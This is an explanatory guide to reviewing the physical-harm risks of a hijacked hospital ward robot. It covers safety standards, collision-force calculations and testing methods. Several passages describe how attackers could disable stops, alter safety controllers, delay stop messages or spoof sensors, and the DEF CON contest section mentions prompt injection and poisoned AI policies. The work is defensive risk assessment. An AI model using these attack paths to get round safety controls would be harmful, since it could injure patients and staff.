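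Suppose an attacker gains root access to the ward robot's main computer. The check on proposed actions fails because it runs on that computer. The speed limit holds only if the main computer can't write to the safety controller. The scanner's stop holds if the scanner has its own cable to the safety controller and nobody can redraw its zones over the network. The wired emergency stop still works, but the nurse may not know to press it, because the attacker can falsify the screen, as Quarta and colleagues did with the factory arm's pendant. The reviewer marks each limit "holds", "fails" or "unknown", and repeats this for every attack path because another attacker may start somewhere else.

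### What a performance level measures

A robot's safety manual may state that its protective stop meets "PL d" or "PL e". These are performance levels from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, which range from a to e, with e the most reliable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers determine the level. They consider how much redundancy the design has, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of dangerous failures the system detects automatically, and how well it resists faults that disable several parts at once. From these they estimate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which determines the level.

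Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, cite one of the company's reference designs for an emergency stop. The parts that detect the button press contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety PLC 5, and the two contactors that cut the power 1.45. The total is about 7.35, or one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous running.

The contactors, heavy electrical switches, provide redundancy because either one can cut the power alone. But engineers also account for failures with a common cause, such as overheating, that disable both channels. In one calculation, Ding and colleagues assume that these make up 10% of failures. If each contactor had a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance of losing both would then be about one in 100,000, rather than the one in 100 million expected if they failed independently.

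None of these figures accounts for an attacker. When someone uses the correct password to upload a new program to a safety PLC, no part has failed. Self-tests look for faults such as a contactor stuck shut, and the contactors still work. Two redundant channels running the same altered program will agree. A performance level is good evidence that a stop will work when nobody has tampered with it, but it is almost no help in judging whether an intruder can disable the stop.

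The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now treats the reliability of safety functions and cyber threats separately. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The new edition requires performance level (PL) d for most robots and PL b for small, slow ones, whose arms weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 0.25 metres per second. It also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover.

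The 2025 edition also covers checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short number calculated from the settings, and it almost always changes when they do. A reviewer can record the checksum at installation and compare it on later visits, preferably with a tool that doesn't rely on the robot's own screen. But the standard excludes medical robots and service robots that interact with the public, so the hospital can borrow its requirements but can't claim that it covers the ward robot.

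### Whether fixed limits are enough

Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should stay under deterministic control, separate from the AI. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. The AI can then determine how the robot does a task but not whether the safety rules apply. This is sound advice, but who controls the model can still matter even with fixed limits in place.

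A safety limit holds against a hostile command for whatever it restricts, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the limit. If a motor and its gears physically can't turn a joint faster than a certain speed, no prompt or hostile command will make them.

But an attacker may be able to change a deterministic limit. An altered program on a MiR safety PLC would be just as deterministic as the original, and would consistently fail to stop the robot for people. In 2017, IOActive's researcher broke into the controller of a simulated arm and changed its safety limits. Janosik himself recommends several independent controls, which are a better safeguard than determinism alone.

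A robot can also be dangerous while staying within its limits. An arm that moves a blade towards a person's hand at 0.1 metres per second is well within any ordinary speed limit, and the arm in the toy-knife experiment could have followed its plan that slowly. Gao and colleagues give the milder example of a robot that obeys its force and speed limits while carrying a cup to a destination the attacker chose. On the ward, it might bring water to a patient who mustn't drink before an operation. To prevent this, a safety check needs information about what the robot is carrying and who is in the bed.

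### Checking the task before the robot moves

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a check of this kind. Its six stages would handle "take water to bed 4" roughly as follows.

1. A language model lists the hazards of the command itself, then of the room, then of the person in the bed. At each level it considers physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as a jug left where someone could trip on it. It also lists missing information, such as whether the patient is allowed to drink.
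2. The system matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, with conditions that would prevent the harm.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. The system rejects the command if it carries a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers to a person if critical information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise, it authorises the command.
4. The system combines the conditions from the matching templates into a "contract" for this task.
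5. A planner writes the steps, and a program works through them symbolically to check that none would break the contract.
6. While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action. If it finds a violation, it halts the robot and blocks all further actions.

The team tested the first three stages on 230 commands, which included 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
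|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check plans against rules. SafeGate had the best balance, since a hospital would soon switch off a check that refused half of its ordinary requests. But zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the commands came from the team's own benchmark. SafeGate also asked for more information on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right response, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

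SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. The team ran trials on a real robot but reports them only in general terms, without counts.

RoboGuard did poorly on SafeGate's test commands, but in another test that Gao and colleagues describe, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 92.3% to 2.3%. That test measured resistance to hostile prompts, whereas many of SafeGate's commands were dangerous because of missing information or later consequences, which RoboGuard's rules didn't cover. A buyer should therefore ask what kind of danger a safety check was tested against before relying on its score.

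For a physical risk review, the main gap is that Obi and colleagues report no test with an attacker. The third stage applies fixed rules to a list of hazards that a language model writes in the first stage. If a hostile sign or a false scene description kept a hazard off that list, the rules would have nothing to reject, and the system would authorise the action by default. The monitor checks only before and after an action, so it could miss a dangerous swing in the middle.

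An attacker could bypass SafeGate's check by sending speed commands through the middleware. Feng and colleagues note that a compromised controller can produce abnormal movements while the high-level logic looks normal. SafeGate might then approve a safe plan that the arm doesn't follow. It is useful against unsafe requests, but a hospital would still need limits closer to the motors.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

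Cutting the power is the classic way to make a machine safe. Under the machinery standard IEC 60204-1, a category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt. A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. The ward robot's wheeled base stays upright, though its arm needs brakes to avoid dropping.

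Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the usual standards assume that a machine is safe once it has no power. A humanoid must keep sensing and moving to stay upright, so its safe state depends on working software. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare its stop to category 1, although a stop that leaves the power on to keep the robot upright looks more like category 2.

A team built a work cell around a Unitree G1 EDU to find out how much of a safety stop certified equipment could handle. When someone breaks a light beam across the open side of the cell, a safety PLC sends a wireless stop message, and a program on the robot tells the walking software to halt. Certified equipment handles the stop only as far as the wireless message. The program on the robot runs on an ordinary onboard computer with no safety rating, alongside the software that keeps the robot balanced.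 The robot also had its own lidar-based stop, but the team left it out of the safety case because nobody had established its independence.

The arrangement does poorly on the independence test. Laflamme's attacks gave root access to the G1 EDU, so a reviewer should ask whether an intruder with that access could discard the stop message, which Ding and colleagues didn't test.

The light beam, PLC and radio together normally take no more than a tenth of a second. The robot then needs between 0.3 and 1 second to stop, partly because it may have to put a raised foot down first. The team gives the worst-case total as about 1.1 seconds. They seem to assume a normal radio delay, since the longest delay the system tolerates would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

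The team also cut the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes in 12 independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) frames the problem as a question: "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained software to estimate whether the G1 humanoid can still stop upright. If it can't, the software makes the joints resist movement so that the robot falls in a more controlled way.

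In simulation, the robot stopped upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions, but became less reliable at around 2 to 3 metres per second. A separate simulation tested how well the system decided whether to attempt a stop. The system approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. It also rejected about one in ten stops that would have worked, which would have made the robot fall unnecessarily.

The team then tried five motions on a real G1, 30 times each. Stops failed 1 to 3 times in 30 for the three easiest motions and 28 times in 30 for the hardest. For the second-hardest, the paper reports a 50% failure rate in its comparison with simulation but only 1 failure in 30 in its list of counts. The team hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so it inferred these failures from the software's own estimates. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the large difference between the easiest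 and hardest motions.

An attacker who controls a humanoid's movements may be able to put it in a state where no stop can keep it upright. A review that lists an emergency stop should therefore also list the speeds and movements at which the stop works, and whether an intruder could exceed them. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed to what the robot can recover from and adding physical protection against falls. A barrier that keeps people out of falling range works even if the attacker controls every computer on the robot.

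Standards for robots that need active control to stay upright are still being developed. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address them. A new standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so even the finished standard wouldn't cover a humanoid on a hospital ward.

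### False stops

An attacker may also want the robot to stop. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) gives the example of a manufacturer that triggers the software emergency stop on a rival's robots to halt production. On the ward, an attacker might stop the robot while it is handing a jug to a patient.

Making a stop easier to trigger protects people from a moving robot, but it can also make it easier for an attacker to stop the robot. For each stop, the reviewer should record who can prevent it and who can cause it. A wired button does well on both counts, since an attacker has to be next to the robot to press it. A stop that anyone on the Wi-Fi can trigger without a password is open to misuse, even if it always works when a nurse needs it.

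Repeated false stops can also wear down the staff. In the Siemens cell, a person has to clear the area and confirm a reset before the robot moves again, which prevents a surprise restart. But after the tenth unexplained stop in a shift, a busy nurse may confirm without looking, or ask the installer to shrink the scanner's zone. An attacker who caused the stops would then have weakened the limit without access to its settings.

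## Estimating the harm a reachable movement could do

After checking the limits, the reviewer has a list of movements that an attacker could still cause. To judge how these movements could injure someone, the reviewer has to estimate how hard the arm would hit, which part of the body it would hit, and whether the person could recoil. Most of these estimates take only a calculator and a few figures about the robot, but small changes in the assumptions can change the results a lot.

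### How hard an arm hits

ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, sets a maximum force for each of 12 body regions and gives a formula that converts that force to a speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of these limits, reports that ISO moved them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot installations.

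The formula treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the flesh. On contact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. The spring then holds energy of ½μv², and a spring under force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

v = F / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R and m_R = M/2 + m_L.

- v is the permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
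- F is the maximum force for that body region, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body region, in newtons per metre.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body region, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision.
- m_R is the robot's effective mass, M the total mass of its moving parts, and m_L the mass of its load, including any tool.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two effective masses and is always smaller than either.

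Suppose the ward robot's arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries a 2 kg jug, so m_R is 12 kg. A hand has a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg, according to the values reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). For a brief blow to a body part that can recoil, the force limit doubles everywhere except the head and face, according to *Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers. The reduced mass is 0.57 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second.

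The chest has the same force limit, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. This gives a reduced mass of 9.2 kg and a permitted speed of 0.58 metres per second. The arm is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest because the hand is light and moves aside on impact.

A hand caught against a bed rail can't move aside. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite in that case, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 12 kg. With the force limit kept at 140 newtons instead of doubled, the permitted speed falls to 0.15 metres per second, about a ninth of the speed for a free hand.

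An attacker has no reason to keep to these speeds, so the last column below repeats the calculation at 2 metres per second, an assumed top speed for this arm.

| Contact | Force limit | Permitted speed | Calculated force at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 410 N |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.15 m/s | 1,900 N |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.58 m/s | 960 N |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 0.26 m/s | 1,100 N |
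| Face, free to move | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 980 N |

Estimating harm from the robot's top speed is normal practice even without an attacker. DGUV tells people who measure contact forces to ignore any speed or force limit that isn't a safety function, and to assume the worst the robot can do. A security reviewer also ignores safety functions that the attacker could disable.

The speed formula covers only the first blow. If the arm then keeps pushing a trapped hand against the rail, the force depends on the motors. An arm that can push with 200 newtons will exceed the 140-newton limit however slowly it was moving at contact. The reviewer therefore needs the arm's maximum pushing force as well as its top speed, and should ask how staff would free a trapped person. DGUV requires a way to do this, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

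### How well the formula matches measurements

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the formula on four commercial arms, using a fixed measuring device in place of a trapped hand. They chose speeds at which the formula predicted a force of 280 newtons. The eight readings ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, so the highest was about 50% above the prediction. But for a person's back, the formula mostly overestimated the force.

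They also found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently. One definition depends on whether the body part can recoil, and the other also depends on how long the contact lasts. A brief blow to a trapped hand doesn't clearly fit either kind. The permitted speed for the same four arms was either about 1.3 metres per second or between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the reading, so two competent reviewers could set limits that differ by a factor of three or more. Trapping is easy to arrange on a ward full of beds, walls and door frames, so the lower range is safer to use.

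The force of a collision also depends on the arm's position. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two robot arms down onto a measuring device 934 times. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and it was generally higher near the robot's base and low down. The formula gives the same force throughout the workspace because it uses half the moving mass for every pose. Zanella and colleagues note that this is usually cautious but underestimates the effective mass in some poses. An attacker who controls the joints can choose one of those poses.

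Control software can make a collision gentler. In Svarny's tests, the UR10e arm bounced back on contact and never clamped the device. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it can move faster within the limits. Both benefits last only while that software is running. To estimate the harm an attacker could do by controlling the motors, the reviewer should use the arm's real mass and assume that it won't back away.

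### What the limits say about injury

A force above the limit makes the contact unacceptable, but a reviewer can't tell from that alone whether to expect a bruise or a broken rib. The pressure limits come from a German study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. The published limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications, and DGUV places them below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale.

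In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of these limits preliminary. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, reports that nobody had verified the stiffness values by experiment, and warns that combining new limits with the old values could put workers at serious risk. Engineers also disagree about whether the limits are too strict. Svarny and colleagues report that many think they are, but also cite a later study that found pain beginning at lower levels.

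For the hospital, the choice of participants is a bigger problem than the exact numbers, because a blow that wouldn't injure a healthy adult may injure a patient with brittle bones or fragile skin. Although ISO's standard doesn't cover the ward robot, the reviewer can still use its limits to identify dangerous contacts, since a contact that would hurt a healthy adult will hardly be safer for a frail one. But a contact below those limits isn't necessarily safe for a patient.

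Patients in bed also have their heads at the height of the robot's arm. DGUV says factory layouts should rule out contact with the head, and that the eyes and larynx must never be touched. A layout that relies on the robot following its planned path no longer protects the head once an attacker chooses the path.

Sharp objects make the force limits almost useless, because the same force on a smaller area produces more pressure. The lowest pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 for a brief blow. If the arm hits with a corner of 0.1 square centimetres, it reaches the brief-blow limit at 38 newtons, and the permitted speed for a free hand falls from 1.35 to 0.18 metres per second. Scissors have a far smaller contact area still. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the specification covers only blunt contact, with sharp contact to be avoided in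 all cases, so the formula is not valid for a blade. Introducing the specification, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak robot with a knife is acceptable.

Researchers have looked to car safety for better measures of serious injury, such as the Head Injury Criterion, which combines how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger report in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that two early robotics papers entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this mistake inflates the result by a factor of about 300. Zanella and colleagues explain that the data behind such measures come mainly from dead bodies, crash dummies and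 reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about milder injuries. Reviewers have few reliable numbers for the wide range of impacts between those just above the pain limit and those likely to break a skull.

### Stopping before contact

Some robots avoid contact by slowing or stopping as people approach. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that this usually relies on sensors outside the robot, which have to get a message to it in time. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) gives the distance at which the robot must begin a protective stop as

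S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The figures below are assumptions for the ward robot driving at 1 metre per second towards a visitor who is approaching it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the visitor walks before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
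| S_s | How far it travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the visitor | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.05 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.14 m |

The two get 0.89 metres closer before the robot stops, which is the sum of the first three terms. The remaining 0.25 metres allows for ordinary errors. If an attacker delays the stop message, the gap shrinks by 2.6 metres for every second of delay, so a tenth of a second uses up the whole allowance. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the two collide while the robot is still moving at about half its original speed.

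A false reading has a similar effect. If the attacker makes the visitor appear half a metre further away, the robot starts braking 0.64 metres from the visitor instead of 1.14, and again hits them before stopping. If the sensor keeps reporting an empty corridor, the robot doesn't brake at all.

A robot that stops slowly needs much more room. The G1 EDU humanoid in Siemens' test cell took up to about 1.1 seconds to stop, and in that time the visitor alone would cover almost 1.8 metres. Faster approaches also require more room. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives 2 metres per second as one of the approach speeds in the 2024 standard for placing protective sensors. At that speed, the ward robot's total would rise from 1.14 to 1.30 metres.

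For each term, the reviewer can ask who could falsify the measurement or delay the message, and how large the error or delay could become before a safety function detected it.

### A falling humanoid

A humanoid can hurt someone without swinging an arm. The energy of a fall is roughly

E = mg(h₁ − h₂),

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of its centre of gravity before and after the fall. For an assumed robot of 60 kg whose centre of gravity drops from 0.9 metres to 0.1, this gives about 470 joules. The ward robot's arm, with an effective mass of 12 kg, carries 24 joules at its assumed top speed.

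The figure is crude because it doesn't separate the energy that goes into a person from the energy that goes into the floor, or account for which part of the robot hits which part of the body. It also leaves out the robot's forward speed and any motor action during the fall, which could soften the impact or, under an attacker's control, make it worse.

Speed also varies along the body. If the robot fell like a uniform rigid pole 1.7 metres long, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real humanoid bends at the knees and hips and would probably land more slowly, but even a small fraction of that speed is far above the speed permitted for contact with a face. The robot might hit a standing adult early in its fall, but it would hit a child or somebody sitting on the floor later, when it is moving faster.

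A robot that falls on a patient can continue to harm them after the impact by pinning them down. A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 newtons, more than four times the force limit for a trapped chest. The floor would usually carry part of that weight, but the patient may not be able to lift the rest.

### Harm without a collision

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) suggests listing everything worth protecting before considering how the robot might harm it. In its example, a humanoid in a kindergarten puts a can 2 centimetres from the edge of a table, and a child who bumps the table could knock the can down. The paper reports no experiment, but this order is sensible because a reviewer who starts from the motors tends to think only of collisions.

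An attacker can hurt someone by opening the gripper. A 2 kg jug that falls 1 metre lands with about 20 joules, nearly as much as the arm carries at full speed. Limiting the arm's speed would not prevent this, because the jug can fall while the arm is stationary. The jug's contents matter too. *Failing Gracefully*, a proposal for planning around robot failures, distinguishes the dangers posed by a robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents, since hot coffee is more dangerous than iced water. The ward's scope record rules out hot drinks, but a hijacked arm might pick one up from a bedside table.

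The proposal multiplies the severity of each harm by the chance that it reaches someone, assuming a failure has already happened. This suits a security review, where the attacker causes the failure. But the proposal estimates that chance from how much the outlines of the robot and the person overlap, seen from above, at a given moment. An attacker can wait until someone is within reach, so the reviewer should assume someone is within reach wherever people regularly pass beneath or beside the load.

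A robot that stops in a fire door harms people by delaying them. The harm depends on how much of the doorway remains open, whether the wheels lock when the power is off, and how many seconds two nurses need to push the robot clear.

A window-cleaning robot is dangerous because it can lose its grip on the glass and fall. Ignoring air resistance, a 1.5 kg robot that falls 10 metres would hit the ground with nearly 150 joules of energy, though a safety line could prevent the fall. Nearly all of that energy comes from the building's height, which the manufacturer can't know. The same loss of suction on a ground-floor window might only crack the robot's casing.

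An exoskeleton is strapped to the person, so there is no approach speed to put into the contact formula. If it applies a torque of 30 newton-metres at the hip and pushes on the thigh 0.4 metres below the joint, the force is 75 newtons, well under the thigh's limit of 220. On a flat floor the wearer may only stumble, but the same push at the top of a staircase could cause a serious fall. The reviewer also has to check whether the motor can bend a joint past its natural range, which a force limit for the skin doesn't cover.

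An attacker might also cause harm by overheating a motor that people touch, or by starting a tool that the robot normally carries switched off. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on stability, temperature and fire, loss of power, trapping, and the shape of tools, according to ISO's list of contents. A reviewer can use those headings as a checklist even where the standard doesn't apply.

### Stating severity as a range

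A single severity score for a command would hide how much the command's effect depends on the situation. Lowering the arm by 20 centimetres does nothing over an empty floor but crushes a hand on a bed rail. *ANNIE*, by Huang and colleagues, doesn't solve this problem either, because its three classes sort actions by the safety rule they break and not by the injury they cause.

The reviewer can instead calculate a low and a high estimate of the harm and record how their assumptions differ. For the ward robot, the low estimate assumes that a safety controller limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second, and the high estimate assumes that the attacker has removed that limit.

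| Contact | Speed limit holds (0.25 m/s) | Speed limit removed (2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 120 N, below the limit of 280 N | 960 N, over three times the limit |
| Hand, trapped | 240 N, above the limit of 140 N if the arm keeps pushing | 1,900 N, far above any limit |
| Face, free to move | 120 N, nearly twice the limit of 65 N | 980 N, fifteen times the limit |
| Severity to record | Pain or minor injury; worse for a frail patient | Serious injury not ruled out |

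The forces in the last column are far outside the range for which anyone has checked the formula, so the reviewer shouldn't present them as predictions. They still show that the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. The reviewer can test the low case the same way. If the real force on the chest were 50% higher than calculated, as in the worst of Kirschner's readings for a trapped hand, it would be 180 newtons, still below the limit.

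A written finding for the chest might be: "If an attacker removes the speed limit, the arm could hit a patient's chest with several times the permitted force. Serious injury is not ruled out. This assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second, a 2 kg load, blunt contact, and a patient who can recoil." If the top speed turns out to be 1 metre per second, anyone can correct the estimate without repeating the review. The likelihood of the attack belongs in a separate entry, because a low feasibility rating doesn't reduce the force of the impact.

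The formula also helps the reviewer decide which missing fact to look for first. The calculated force is proportional to speed, so doubling the top speed doubles the force. Doubling the arm's effective mass from 12 to 24 kg adds only about 1% to the force on a free hand, but 41% to the force on a trapped one. For this ward, the top speed and the places where somebody could get trapped are worth finding out before the arm's exact weight.

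## Testing the physical effect without endangering people

The harm estimates for the ward robot's arm assume a top speed, without establishing whether an attacker could switch off the speed limit. Tests can replace those assumptions with measurements, but running the attack on the ward could injure a patient. The reviewer therefore starts with methods in which nothing moves. A riskier method is worth using only if the safer ones don't answer a question that could change the hospital's decision.

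| Method | Set-up | What the reviewer measures | When to stop | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and settings | A copy of the robot's software | Speed limits, and which computers can change them | The copy and the robot have different versions | Limits hidden in other parts |
| Replaying commands | The real robot with its motors disconnected | Which commands the controller accepts | Any joint moves | Speed, force or balance |
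| Simulation | A software model of the robot and ward | Path, speed and distance from people | The model moves in impossible ways | Reliable contact forces |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers wired to a simulated body | Whether a safety stop triggers, and how fast | The simulator falls behind real time | How the real body moves |
| Tethered robot | The real robot in an enclosure, with dummies and force sensors | Stopping distance, force and pressure | A force passes a preset ceiling or departs from the prediction | How badly a frail patient would be hurt |
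| Supervised site trial | The real robot on the ward, with patients elsewhere | Braking on the real floor, network delay, staff reactions | An unexplained movement, or a patient comes near | Rare events |

### Before anything moves

Reading the settings can answer some questions, such as whether the main computer has permission to rewrite the safety controller's limits. It is less reliable for determining the robot's actual speed and force. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulated and real robots differ, reports that vendors often restrict access to the lowest-level controllers, which may contain hidden filters and rate limits. The arm may therefore be slower than its configuration file specifies.

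To replay commands, the reviewer disconnects the motors, locks the connector so that nobody can restore power by accident, and props up the arm in case a brake releases. The robot then receives the hostile commands while a recorder logs the controller's output to the motor drives. The controller may detect that the joints aren't responding, report a fault and reject every later command, which can look like a defence against the attack. The reviewer should therefore send an ordinary, permitted command first. If the controller rejects that too, the test can't show whether it would block the attack.

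### Simulated robots

There are two ways to simulate an attack. *RobResilience* (2026) applied the effects of attacks directly to the motors of a simulated PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. This quickly shows what would happen if an attacker controlled a particular joint, but it assumes the attacker can gain that control. The other way is to run the robot's own software inside the simulator. This takes longer, but the attack then has to get past the same software checks as on the real robot.

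According to *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), an accurate simulator for a robot that relies on camera images can take months to set up in a new environment. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) instead used a video-generation model, which the Google DeepMind team trained to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The team then edited hazards into the starting image. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team repeated both scenes on a real robot with props and saw the same behaviour.

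The team also compared the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of the robot's policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. A reviewer could use such a simulator to find dangerous scenes worth testing, but shouldn't use its predicted success rates in a risk estimate.

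### The contest at DEF CON 34

In August 2026, hackers attacked simulated robots in a contest at the DEF CON 34 conference in Las Vegas. The security company VicOne (2026) ran it as a "capture the flag" competition, in which teams score by solving set challenges. Each team had its own isolated simulator with models of two robots: Reachy Mini Lite, a small desktop robot, and LeKiwi, a small wheeled base with an arm. The challenges covered six areas:

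- instructions hidden in what the robot's AI model reads
- AI policies that an attacker has poisoned to change the robot's task
- images designed to mislead the robot's perception
- weaknesses in cloud services and their interfaces
- weaknesses in robot communication protocols, including ROS 2 and DDS
- weaknesses in the checks that keep untrusted firmware off the robot

Sixteen teams recorded 25 correct solutions. One challenge, which involved cryptography and firmware flaws, remained unsolved.

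On 9 August, the last day of the conference, VicOne released a free extension for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Developers load a model of their own robot and its task, apply attack scenarios that VicOne has selected, and watch whether the robot strays from its task or exceeds its operating limits. The company's feature list gives the most detail about attacks on vision-language models, such as misleading visual prompts and manipulated sensor readings.

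VicOne has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a fuller assessment under the extension's name, Radeis, and CTFtime lists VicOne's researchers as the organisers of the community that hosted the contest. VicOne interprets the solutions as evidence that attacks on many layers of a robot can change its behaviour. However, its announcements don't report how far or how fast the simulated robots moved, or compare them with real ones. Contest designers also make their challenges solvable, so the 25 solutions are weak evidence of how hard a commercial robot is to attack. The extension may still save a developer some work, but the hospital would need measurements from its own robot.

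### What simulators get wrong

Simulators usually predict where a robot goes better than what happens when it touches something. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three popular simulators with a real cube tossed onto a table and a real two-legged robot landing from a jump. The simulators captured the robot's overall motion and, after tuning, reproduced the cube's impacts surprisingly well, except that they generally failed to capture its bounce. For a patient, the bounce matters because an arm that rebounds does less harm than one that keeps pressing. Walking robots are even harder to simulate, and *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) warns that contact simulation can fail quite often in tasks such as walking.

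Aljalbout and colleagues list many things that simulators tend to leave out or simplify. For the ward robot, some of these gaps would make an attack look less dangerous than it is, and others more dangerous.

| What the simulator leaves out | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Network delays and lost messages | The robot stops too soon, so the danger looks smaller |
| Wet patches on the floor | The robot stops too soon, so the danger looks smaller |
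| Current limits in the motor drives | The arm pushes too hard, so the danger looks greater |
| Virtual walls and automatic slowdowns | The robot goes too far or too fast, so the danger looks greater |
| Lag in the motors | The arm both speeds up and stops too quickly, so the error can go either way |
| Parts that bend or compress on contact | The force can be too high or too low |

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) likewise attributes differences in force and movement between simulated and real robots to motor behaviour that simulators omit.

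Friction is an example of how large these errors can be. On a level floor, a wheeled robot's shortest possible braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheel and floor, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs at least 9 centimetres if μ is 0.6, which is plausible for dry vinyl. If mopping reduces μ to 0.2, it needs at least 26 centimetres. A network delay of 0.1 seconds adds another 10 centimetres.

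A simulator can be better at predicting what an AI model will decide. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, in scenes built both for a real two-armed robot and in simulation. When six models controlled the position of the grippers, they refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% of the time in 612 real trials. The rates differed more when three of the models controlled the joints directly, at 31% in simulation and 41% in 252 real trials. Part of that difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its real trials with a toaster because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

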